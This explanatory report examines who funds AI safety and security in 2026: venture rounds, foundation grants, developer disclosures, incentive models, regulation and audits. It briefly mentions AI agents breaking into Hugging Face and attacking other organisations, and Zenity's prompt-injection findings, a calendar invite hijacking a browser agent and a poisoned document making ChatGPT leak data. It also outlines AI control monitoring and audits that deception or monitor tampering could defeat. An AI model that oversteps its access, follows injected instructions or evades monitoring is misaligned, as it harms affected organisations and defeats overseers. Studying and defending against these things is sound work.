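Large rounds let a company support customers around the world and survive a bad year. They also let a handful of investors decide which approaches get a serious trial. Jewish News' *Israeli cyber startups attract nearly half of all global sector funding* (2026) reports CTech's warning that many of the newly funded companies are tackling similar problems and may struggle to stand out. Some will fail, as 15 well-known security companies did in the third quarter of 2025, by The Trident Radar's count.

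Shares in listed security companies rose after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Investing News Network's *Defense and Security Market Trends* (2026) reports that by late September an analyst at Bernstein was downgrading several of these stocks because he thought prices had risen more than the companies' business justified, while one at Bank of America was raising his price targets. If the Bernstein analyst is right, start-ups will struggle to raise as much as they did in 2026.

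### Companies that sell evaluation and interpretability

Momentum Cyber sorts security companies into 12 sectors, none of which is for evaluating models or examining their internals. *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026), a magazine list, includes red-teaming as one of five segments, but the customers there are mostly companies that use AI rather than train it. Comparing the two kinds of business therefore means looking at each company individually.

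Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, announced $50 million in funding in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors, and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Irregular, which tests what frontier models can do in cyberattacks, announced $80 million in funding in September 2025. Promptfoo, whose software red-teams AI applications, raised $18.4 million in July 2025, and OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy the company.

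These rounds total just under $300 million, less than Cyera raised in September 2026 alone. The list is certainly incomplete, but agent-security companies have raised much more. Software Strategies Blog's *$3.6 Billion in Crunchbase funding, $96 Billion in M&A* (2026) puts the funding of ten agent-security start-ups at $3.6 billion by March. The blog probably defines agent security generously, but even half that sum would be six times the total for the three testing companies.

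The gap is smaller between individual companies. Goodfire raised slightly more in its two rounds than Zenity did in its three. But Goodfire isn't purely a safety company, since its customers also use its methods to adjust models and to learn what a scientific model has discovered. Those uses help explain why investors think it could become very large.

A company that only tests frontier models has perhaps a dozen possible customers, which employ their own testers and can use free testing software. An agent-security company can sell to any large business that uses agents.

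Commercial ownership can also weaken a tester's independence. OpenAI's money may improve Promptfoo's software, but rival developers may hesitate to let an OpenAI subsidiary test their models. An independent evaluator still needs repeat orders from the developers whose models it criticises. METR avoids some of that pressure by not taking payment for its evaluations, but it must find donors instead of investors.

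### Which risks attract the money

The companies in the tables mostly protect their customers from leaks of confidential data and from agents that misuse their access. Customers would bear much of the loss, can see the danger, and already have security budgets. DataTribe estimates that roughly a quarter of the agents companies run can create other agents and pass them working credentials without any check or record. A company that learns its own agents can do this has an obvious reason to buy a tool from Oasis or Astrix.

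DataTribe's comparison of seed rounds with corporate budgets supports this reading. In a survey of 3,887 executives, AI ranked first among planned areas of security spending, and it was also the area where most start-ups were forming. But demand alone does not attract seed money. Executives also planned to spend heavily on staff training and outsourced security, and few start-ups raised seed money for either. Outsourced security is a competitive business that earns steady income but rarely grows fast enough for a venture fund.

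Much less of this money goes to preventing harm to people who aren't customers. When a scammer uses a cloned voice to steal a pensioner's savings, for example, the scammer won't buy a safety tool, the company that made the voice generator loses nothing directly, and the pensioner didn't know she needed protection. Investors do fund some software that detects cloned voices because banks buy it, but it protects the banks' own accounts and transactions. Nobody has a comparable budget to protect teenagers who depend on companion apps, or people who would catch an engineered virus. Governments are the main customers for early outbreak detection, and their budgets for it tend to shrink between outbreaks.

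The best argument against this view is that tools for businesses protect the public too. If a hospital stops an agent from leaking its records, patients benefit without paying for the software. A company that limits its agents' access also makes them less useful to an attacker who wants to reach someone else. According to DataTribe, restricting agents to the access they need cut the rate of security incidents from more than two-thirds to below 20%. Companies that restrict their agents are probably more careful in other ways, so the restriction may not account for the whole drop, but even a much smaller effect would be worth having.

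Security companies also publish some of what they learn. Zenity has shown how a calendar invitation could hijack Perplexity's Comet browser, and how a poisoned document could make ChatGPT leak data from connected services. It also found a critical flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. When the makers of these products fix the flaws, all their users are safer, including those who aren't Zenity customers. Publishing the research also advertises the company, which gives it a reason to continue.

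These benefits are partial because a customer chooses what its monitoring software looks for, and it will usually start with threats to itself. The same software could flag an agent that misleads the public or overloads someone else's website, but only if the customer writes a rule for it. Criminals won't install the software, and small councils and charities may not be able to afford it.

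## What AI developers and foundations spend

Venture investors rarely fund tools for people who can't pay, so much of that work falls to AI developers and charitable foundations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't publish annual figures for safety spending, so outsiders have to estimate it from staff numbers, computing power and research papers. The largest foundations do report totals, which grew very fast in 2026.

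### What developers disclose

A developer that wanted to publish its safety budget would find it hard to define. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but much the same training makes the model follow instructions better, which customers pay for. Security staff protect unreleased models from theft, but they also protect ordinary business systems such as payroll. A company could report a large or small figure from the same accounts, depending on how it classified such work.

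The large sums that developers announce, such as those for Daybreak and Glasswing, are mostly credits for outsiders and don't show how much the companies spend internally.

The cost of a single experiment can sometimes be estimated. When Anthropic compared human researchers with AI agents at repairing faulty models, it paid 28 people $150 an hour for up to eight hours each, or at most $33,600. Five agents working for 48 hours on each of ten faults, at $4 an hour each, would have cost up to $9,600. Training the target models took roughly 800 hours on a graphics processor, which might add $2,400 at $3 an hour. These costs total less than $50,000. Anthropic probably spent far more on salaries for the staff who designed and ran the experiment, but it doesn't publish those figures.

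Staff numbers usually come from former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the safety of highly advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. His count left out people who worked on filters and misuse, whom OpenAI would certainly include. In 2026 OpenAI said that it had assigned a quarter of its product engineers to security flaws. That can't be converted into a sum of money without knowing how many product engineers it had and how long the assignment lasted. If OpenAI had 400 such engineers, each costing $300,000 a year, moving 100 of them for three months would cost $7.5 million, but much of that would be ordinary software security.

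Computing power is the third substitute. The best-known promise of it came in July 2023, when OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Because that amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by 2023 and 2,000 by 2027, the team's 20 units would be 1% of the total. In May 2024 both leaders of the team left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and people familiar with its work told reporters that it never received the promised share. OpenAI published no record of how much computing power it delivered, so outsiders heard about the shortfall only because staff resigned.

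### Counting publications

Research papers are public, so anyone can count them. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected the title and date of every item on OpenAI's and Anthropic's research blogs and in Google DeepMind's publications index. He gave each title to Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, which estimated the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded the safety probability to yes or no.

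For each company, Finke fitted a line showing how the chance that a new item was about safety changed over time. The line is made of connected straight segments, so it can bend but can't jump from one month to the next. He also calculated 90% confidence intervals around it.

| Company | Items | Period | Average per year | Trend in the safety share | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 blog posts | 2016–2025 | 6 | Rising | Few posts, and apparently a higher bar for publishing them |
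| Anthropic | 86 blog posts | 2021–2025 | 17 | Falling | Leaves out posts that appear only on its separate alignment blog |
| Google DeepMind | 233 papers | 2023–2025 | 78 | Rising slightly | Includes scientific work unrelated to chatbots |

Anthropic's fall surprised Finke most. He concluded that its reputation as "the safety company" mostly dates from 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI. He also offered a more innocent explanation, that Anthropic's product teams have become more visible.

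An invented example shows how strong that effect could be. A company has 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects. It publishes 80% of the safety projects and 10% of the capabilities projects, which gives 16 safety items and 8 capabilities items. Safety therefore appears to be 67% of its research, when the true share is 20%. The next year it publishes 25% of its capabilities projects because it has a popular coding product to sell. There are now 20 capabilities items, and the apparent safety share drops to 44%, although the true share is still 20%.

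Companies have good commercial reasons to publish unevenly. A commenter on Finke's cross-post pointed out that developers rarely share research that improves their best models, and argued that the question can't be answered from public data. Finke had expected companies to publish successful results after about six months. The commenter's view seems more likely, since a method that gives a company a lead is most valuable while rivals don't have it. If so, publication counts overstate the safety share at all three companies, by amounts outsiders can't measure.

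Other distortions affect single companies. Another commenter noticed that Finke's program had missed Anthropic's alignment blog, which would make Anthropic's share too low, and Finke agreed that a second version should include it. DeepMind publishes a lot of science, so safety looks like a smaller part of its work than it is of its language model research. But Finke thinks DeepMind's list, which contains papers, reflects how researchers spend their time better than the front page of a company blog does.

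The numbers are also small. If OpenAI published six posts in a year and each had an even chance of being about safety, then in about 22% of years at least five would be about safety or at least five would not. A year of "mostly safety" or "hardly any safety" could easily be luck. In the cross-post, Finke adds that the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, which leaves little support for any ranking.

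A post that sums up a year's work by 20 people also counts the same as a short note. Finke suggests counting preprints instead, perhaps weighted by the number of authors. That would be better, but it would still miss work that companies don't publish. He recommends the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade the companies' practices. The grades are useful for comparing companies but don't measure spending either.

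### The OpenAI Foundation, from promise to payment

The OpenAI Foundation's spending is easier to follow because US charities have to file tax returns. According to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the non-profit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit business. In 2024 the non-profit received $4,433 in contributions and gave out $7.6 million in grants.

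A restructuring in October 2025 left the OpenAI Foundation in control of OpenAI with a stake of about 26%. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million, according to a New York Times report on its tax return excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It ended the year with about $167 billion, of which $140.2 billion was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Nearly all of this was a claim on one company that had not yet listed on a stock exchange.

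| Date | Sum | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $25 billion | Health and AI resilience together | Pledge with no time frame |
| During 2025 | About $41 million | More than 200 organisations | Grants awarded |
| March 2026 | At least $1 billion | Several programmes, over the next year | Pledge |
| June 2026 | More than $130 million | AI resilience | Grants being finalised |
| October 2026 | $50 million | 163 community non-profits | Grants awarded |
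| Early December 2026 | $1 billion | All programmes, over eight months | Grants approved, with several hundred million dollars paid |

Hardly any of the 2025 money went to AI risk. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that $40.5 million went to 208 non-profits through a fund for community organisations. That left about half a million dollars for everything else. In 2024, when the total was much smaller, the non-profit gave $1 million to a fund for AI safety research and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for superalignment research.

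The resilience grants that Zaremba described in June equal about 0.5% of the $25 billion pledge and 13% of the $1 billion planned for the year. By December OpenAI's foundation had approved its first $1 billion, about four months ahead of schedule, which is a rate of $1.5 billion a year. At that rate, the foundation would take nearly 17 years to reach $25 billion even if all the money went to health and resilience, and some of it goes to jobs and community programmes.

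The December figures don't show how much of the money reached resilience projects. In June Zaremba promised to share the grants publicly soon, but at the start of October the OpenAI Foundation's website still illustrated its resilience programme with his June article, which names no recipients. By contrast, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), published the same day, lists all 163 winners of its community grants, which average about $307,000. Without a similar list for resilience, outsiders can't check which tools the $130 million is paying for.

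Zaremba's article describes what the foundation wants to fund. In biology it will favour protection that works against any pathogen, including protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. These are resilience measures, but an air filter isn't an AI risk tool in the sense used here. The model safety work fits much better because it would support independent institutions that evaluate models and public infrastructure for checking that companies deploy them safely. In cybersecurity the foundation plans to focus on organisations that can't afford to protect themselves, which security start-ups therefore tend to neglect. The money for young people will first go to independent research on how AI affects them.

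The $1 billion the OpenAI Foundation approved is about 0.6% of its assets. US law requires private foundations to distribute roughly 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so the rule doesn't apply to it. It has some reason to spend slowly, since shares in an unlisted company are harder to sell than bonds and a small team can waste a lot of money by hurrying. In August it was still advertising more than 20 jobs, including one to run its grant operations.

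Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP that tax forms show only the financial side of the non-profit, and that it is equally important to ask whether the product serves humanity as the founders intended. By that standard, how the foundation uses its control over OpenAI could matter more than any grant. In September, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led safety work at CAISI's predecessor, joined the foundation's board.

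### Coefficient Giving and the smaller funders

Coefficient Giving, the US grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has funded AI safety for about a decade and is now the field's largest donor among those with public totals. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the organisation's commitments for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field).

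| Year | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | More than $150 million by about September |

In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million to its AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts Coefficient's giving to all causes in 2025 at over $1 billion, so about a third went to AI.

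These figures are commitments, and many cover several years. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* records a grant of $28,675,000 over three years, or about $9.6 million a year, to FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems trustworthy. If Coefficient's typical grant lasts two to three years, its $1 billion works out at perhaps $330 million to $500 million of spending a year. The FAR.AI grant also pays for internships, fellowships and a governance team, so only part of it will produce software or tests.

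Some of the money pays for methods that have become tools elsewhere. Coefficient helped to start Redwood Research, which developed an approach called AI control. In a typical version, a weaker, trusted model scores each piece of work by a stronger, untrusted model, and people check the few most suspicious pieces. The aim is to stay safe even if the stronger model is trying to cause harm. This complements ordinary evaluations, which mostly test whether a model would try to. FAR.AI researchers helped to show that a simple adversary could beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, by steering it into positions it misjudged. Work like this rarely becomes a product, but testers can use it to decide where to look.

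The other funders are much smaller. Schmidt Sciences, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, awarded $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in February 2025, an average of about $370,000 each. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the AI Safety Fund has had just over $10 million since late 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the forum as an industry body, paid into the fund alongside Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund supports independent research and standardised evaluations. The non-profit that ran it announced its own closure in June 2025.

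Over about three years, four of the world's richest technology companies and their partners put roughly as much into this fund as Coefficient committed on an average day in August 2026. The companies also give through other channels, but this fund was supposed to be their joint effort.

### Money that depends on share prices

Much more funding may be coming. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate of roughly $300 billion over several years.

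People who made their money in AI may not spend it on AI risk. Fortune gives the example of a campaign against factory farming that raised $2.3 million, helped by informal dinners at AI companies. If 5% of the $40 billion went to managing AI risks, that would be $2 billion a year, twice what Coefficient planned to commit in 2026. At 1% it would be $400 million, which would be useful but less than half of Coefficient's planned commitment.

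Stan mainly argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on AI companies' valuations. If those valuations fell, the people who check the companies could lose funding just as the companies cut their own costs. The danger is plausible, since EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion between September and November, with quarterly results nearly 20% below its own projections. The OpenAI Foundation could absorb a large fall better than most funders. If its assets halved, spending $1.5 billion a year would still use less than 2% of them, as long as it could find buyers for its shares. Donors who haven't yet sold any shares are more exposed, as are the small non-profits hoping for their grants.

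### Who pays the overseers

Most of the people who check AI developers rely on those developers for money, access to models, or both. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project and the model credits for the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab put government bodies in a similar position. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) names the American Enterprise Institute and the Progressive Policy Institute among the winners of OpenAI's grants for studying AI's economic and social effects. The recipients span the political spectrum, which gives some protection against party bias but none against bias towards OpenAI, because any of them may want another grant.

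Funders seldom need to censor research to influence it, because they choose which questions get money and grantees know who will decide on renewal. A group that depends on one developer's grants might report honestly on that company's filters but never propose studying whether the company should have released the model.

The OpenAI Foundation has the sharpest conflict of interest. It describes itself as a separate corporation that operates independently, yet Bret Taylor chairs both its board and the company's, and its wealth consists almost entirely of OpenAI shares. If an evaluator it funds published a finding that reduced the company's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, more than all the grants it approved in eight months. Its charitable mission obliges its trustees to disregard that potential loss, and they may well do so.

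Money from other foundations creates fewer conflicts of interest, but it doesn't remove them. OpenAI chose Redwood as one of the two groups that investigated its agents after the Hugging Face break-in. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient still finances Redwood, and Stan puts the grant at $36 million. Redwood could therefore have upset OpenAI without losing its income. However, Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led. A sceptic at OpenAI could say that investors in a rival were paying the people who investigated its agents.

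Coefficient has been widening its donor base. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that donors other than herself and Moskovitz provided over $200 million of its 2025 giving, which is up to a fifth of the total.

The case for accepting this money is that few other funders have as much to give. Congress gives CAISI up to $10 million a year, while Coefficient's biosecurity grants alone were about 15 times that in the first part of 2026. If evaluators refused every donor with a stake in AI, many would have almost no funding, and a conflicted evaluator that publishes its methods is better than none. This is a strong argument for taking the money now, but a weaker one for keeping the arrangement as it is.

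Access is harder to get than funding, because only the developer can grant it. The investigation by METR and Redwood is the best evidence of this so far. Their funding doesn't seem to have silenced them, since they published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. OpenAI imposed the limits that mattered by giving them only six days on site, and an extra $36 million from any donor wouldn't have extended that time.

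Funders can easily reduce some of the financial conflict of interest. A funder can pay several years in advance, so that it can't punish a bad report by stopping the next instalment. It can also let outsiders choose the projects and cap its share of any evaluator's income at, say, a quarter. The OpenAI Foundation already gives its community groups unrestricted grants and lets them use any company's AI tools or none, and the same terms would suit the people who test models.

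A compulsory fee would go further. In the United States, listed companies and brokers pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors, and they can't withhold the money even if they dislike an inspection. A 0.1% levy on $50 billion of revenue would raise $50 million a year from OpenAI alone, five times CAISI's budget. Only a government can impose such a fee, and it would also have to require access to the models.

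## Why firms buy or neglect these tools: incentives, rules, audits and insurance

A company that buys an AI risk tool pays the full price but usually gets only part of the benefit. The rest goes to people outside the company, such as those who avoid a scam or an outage. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend too little, even if it calculates them correctly. Fines, audits and insurance can change this by making the company bear more of the harm.

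### How much a firm spends when others bear the harm

Suppose an AI product would cause $100 million of harm on average if its seller spent nothing on prevention. This could be a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. Risk tools reduce the harm, but each extra $1 million achieves less than the one before:

expected harm = A·e^(−ks)

A is the $100 million, s is the firm's spending in millions of dollars, and k measures how well the tools work. When k is 0.1, each extra $1 million removes about 9.5% of the remaining harm.

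The firm bears a share θ of the harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. It gains by spending more until another dollar saves it only a dollar. That happens at

s* = ln(θkA) ÷ k

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Share of harm the firm bears | What it spends | Expected harm left | Spending plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $23m | $10m | $33m |
| Half | $16m | $20m | $36m |
| A quarter | $9m | $40m | $49m |
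| A tenth or less | Nothing | $100m | $100m |

The firm that bears a quarter of the harm stops spending at about $9 million. Another $1 million would prevent $3.8 million of harm, but only about $950,000 of that would fall on the firm. It spends $14 million less than a firm that bears all the harm, and $30 million more harm results.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives several reasons why a firm may spend too little on safety. A firm can't pay out more than it owns, so one worth $2.5 billion bears at most a quarter of a $10 billion disaster, even if a court makes it liable for all of it. It may also expect the government to rescue it. Overconfident founders can underestimate the risk. Safety research also helps rivals who didn't pay for it, and a race for customers favours spending on features.

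Doubts about the tools can also reduce spending. If the firm that bears a quarter of the harm thinks its tools are half as good as they are (k = 0.05), it will spend only $4.5 million. A firm that bears all the harm would respond to weaker tools by spending more, about $32 million. Buyers mostly lack independent tests of guard models and agent-security products. Such tests could therefore increase spending among the firms with the weakest incentives, provided the products do well.

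The numbers are invented, and real firms don't know A or k. But whenever extra spending has diminishing returns, a firm that bears less of the harm will spend less or, at most, the same.

### Competition among companies that use AI

Many companies rent a model from a developer and build a product on it, so both the developer and the company can spend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this supply chain as a game in which one provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs but sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancellations, and the agency pays for the mistake.

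In the game, the provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each firm then bargains with the provider over its access fee, decides how much safety training to add, and chooses how much to sell. In the main version, the provider bears none of the cost of accidents. It invests in safety only because a safer model is worth more to customers, which raises the fees it can charge.

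Tsoy measures safety spending by the amount of training data it buys:

cost per unit sold = a + b ÷ (effective safety data)^β

The constant a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for imperfect training, and β measures how quickly the penalty shrinks with more data. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the penalty. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb used a curve of the same form in their classic 2002 model of spending on information security. The provider's data counts for less than the firm's own because it is less relevant to the firm's work.

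Each firm aims for a target level of safety and supplies whatever the provider hasn't. If the target is 500 examples and the provider's work is equivalent to 100, the firm collects 400. If the provider raises its contribution to 200, the firm collects only 300 and the product is no safer. Total safety rises only if the provider's contribution alone exceeds the target.

Competition generally makes firms invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A travel agency that cuts its costs wins customers from other agencies, which benefits the agency but not the industry, so each agency spends more than they would jointly choose. Tsoy's formulas imply that, with β at 1, five firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) would aim for about 53% more safety data than would maximise their combined profit.

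But more rivals can also lower the total, because each firm sells less and so gains less from making its product safer. With the same settings, going from two firms to five cuts each firm's target by about 17%. With enough firms, the total starts to rise again, because the provider can earn a return on the same safety work from every customer.

A model provider tends to invest too little in safety because it bargains with one customer at a time and gets only part of the value it creates. Together, its customers might gladly pay more for a safer model, but negotiating separately does not lead them to do so.

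Subsidies can raise safety spending without cutting profits, but the effect depends on who receives them. Tsoy finds that while firms are still adding their own training, only a subsidy to the firms raises total safety spending. A subsidy to the provider helps when the provider's work already exceeds the firms' target.

Subsidies are also expensive. In the earlier illustration, a government could get the firm that bears a quarter of the harm to spend $23 million by paying three-quarters of its bill. This would cost taxpayers about $17 million and prevent $30 million of expected harm, but about $7 million of the subsidy would replace money the firm would have spent anyway.

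Fines and minimum safety standards need no such funds, but they cut profits. Tsoy finds that very strict ones could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Splitting existing liability between the provider and its customers changes nothing, because the provider passes its share on to them through higher fees.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that all firms are alike and that regulators enforce rules perfectly. The most important limit is that the model includes only the costs that accidents impose on the firms. An agency loses money when its own customers complain, but it may lose nothing when a fraudster uses its chatbot to deceive someone else. Firms can therefore spend more than is best for the industry but less than is best for the public. Tsoy adds harm to consumers in an appendix and finds that it doesn't always justify more investment, because safer products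 are cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of them, and because some accidents are too hard to prevent.

### Rules that create customers

A rule can make a firm bear a larger share of harm or require it to take specific actions. Rules in 2026 vary greatly in how much pressure they put on firms.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it leads them to buy or build | Pressure to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on systems that produce sexual images without consent, or child abuse material (from 2 December 2026) | Providers and users of such systems | Output filters, refusal training, abuse detection | Fines of up to €35m or 7% of turnover |
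| EU duties on general-purpose models (from August 2025) | Model developers | Documentation, and evaluations for the most capable models | Fines of up to €15m or 3% of turnover since August 2026 |
| EU duties on high-risk systems (from December 2027 and August 2028) | Uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices | Governance software, testing | None until those dates |
| Illinois Senate Bill 315 (from January 2027) | The largest frontier developers | Risk assessments, incident reporting, outside audits | State law |
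| White House accord (September 2026) | Six technology companies | Internal monitoring, outside audits, a board committee | Publicity only |

The EU's new ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes shows how a law can create demand for a tool. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, explains that a general image generator can break the law if it lacks adequate safeguards and could foreseeably produce such images without major changes. The law's introductory notes give filters and refusal training as examples of safeguards. The firm thinks a provider that relied only on its terms of use would struggle to show it had done enough. A developer therefore needs a filter and evidence that it works. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence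 pushback* (2026).

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion. If the developer thought it had a 1% chance of receiving that fine in a given year, the threat would justify spending about €15 million a year on extra precautions.

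The chance of enforcement is no longer negligible. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January over their agents' attacks on other organisations. The Commission says that so far it has only asked questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups are pressing EU leaders to back full enforcement, which suggests the groups aren't confident it will happen.

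The EU postponed its high-risk rules, which would probably create the most customers for these tools because they cover ordinary employers, banks and hospitals. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules generally won't cover a system already in use when they start to apply, unless its design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch early, and perhaps to avoid redesigns that would make their systems safer.

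In the United States, states have gone further than Congress. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that in July Illinois followed New York and California in passing a frontier AI law, with a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger (Fox 32 Chicago, *New Illinois laws in 2027*). The law's main novelty is a yearly independent audit of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The audits start in 2028 (Tam, *United States*).

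The White House accord also calls for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia to get outside audits, but companies lose only some reputation if they ignore it. It may still help auditors, because a developer that has to buy an audit for Illinois can use the same one to keep its promise to the White House.

Demand for these tools can fall when the law that created it is repealed. Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required companies to assess the impact of AI systems that make important decisions about people, and would have given a legal defence to companies that followed a recognised framework and found and fixed their own violations. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the state repealed both provisions in May, before they took effect. The replacement requires notices, explanations and human review of decisions. Companies that had bought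 software to earn the defence now have much less legal reason to keep it.

Illinois's audit requirement could also be undone. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas including third-party auditing. One of its sponsors, the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed in November that stricter state laws should survive. According to CBS News, an industry association told Capitol News Illinois that conflicting state laws hurt start-ups. That complaint is reasonable for chatbot rules but weak for a law that applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

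### What governance software does with a rule

For a European bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan, governance software turns the EU's rules on high-risk systems into a list of tasks for staff.

The software first creates an inventory entry for the loan system, recording its owner, the company that supplied the model and the data it uses. Someone in the bank then answers a questionnaire about what the system does. Because credit scoring is on the EU's high-risk list, the software classifies the system as high-risk and attaches the duties that apply from December 2027. If the owner wrongly describes the system as a tool that only "supports" loan officers, the software may misclassify it and attach too few duties.

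Next, the software builds an evidence file. It links each duty to a document or test result, such as a record of the training data or a check for unequal treatment of applicants, and shows what is missing. One test can serve as evidence for several sets of rules, including the voluntary standards of NIST and ISO, the international standards body. But the file mainly shows that the bank ran a test, so even a poor test can fill a gap in it.

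Once the system is running, the software can send an alert when the supplier changes the model or when approval rates for one group fall sharply. Some products can also block an action that breaks a policy. The version history could have legal value because a significant redesign can bring an older system under the rules.

The Act lets providers assess most of the high-risk systems on its list themselves, including credit scoring, so it will probably create more demand for software than for outside audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) incorrectly says that high-risk systems must undergo an external assessment before release.

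There is little evidence that the software works. In a Gartner survey of 360 organisations in 2025, those that used governance platforms were 3.4 times as likely to achieve "high effectiveness" in AI governance. Well-run organisations are more likely to buy such software, so the platforms may explain only a small part of the difference. The survey also measured how well organisations governed AI, not how much harm they prevented. A better test would introduce the software in some departments before others and compare their incidents. Gartner's 20% saving on regulatory costs is a projection.

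There is demand for better record-keeping. BCG's *Trust Imperative 5.0* (2026), based on documents and about 20 interviews across ten countries, found that governments still kept much of their evidence in spreadsheets. One agency identified 71 points at which different teams asked for the same or nearly the same information. Software that stores each answer for reuse would remove much of that work. It couldn't fix other problems officials described, such as not knowing who makes the final decision or how much evidence is enough. Some officials also said they governed trivial uses so heavily that people abandoned those uses, and software that makes questionnaires easy to send could make this worse.

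### Third-party audits

Regulators, customers and insurers can use an outside audit to check whether a developer's safety claims are true. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous checking of those claims by independent experts with secure access to non-public information. Miles Brundage, the lead author, founded the non-profit AVERI to promote such audits.

They propose four levels of assurance. The cost estimates are their own, given "with very high uncertainty".

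| Level | How the audit works | What it can find | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | One team works for a few weeks, relying heavily on what the company says | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that take skill to draw out, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Accredited auditors gather direct evidence for several months | Careless practice, selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas they didn't sample, secret training runs | About $1 million or more |
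| 3, high | Several auditors have continuous access for years, and someone other than the company pays | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Auditors add hardware checks and surprise inspections, probably with government help | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

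Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced developers. Nobody can yet carry out the top two levels. Brundage and colleagues think heavy investment might make level 3 possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but they are unsure about both dates.

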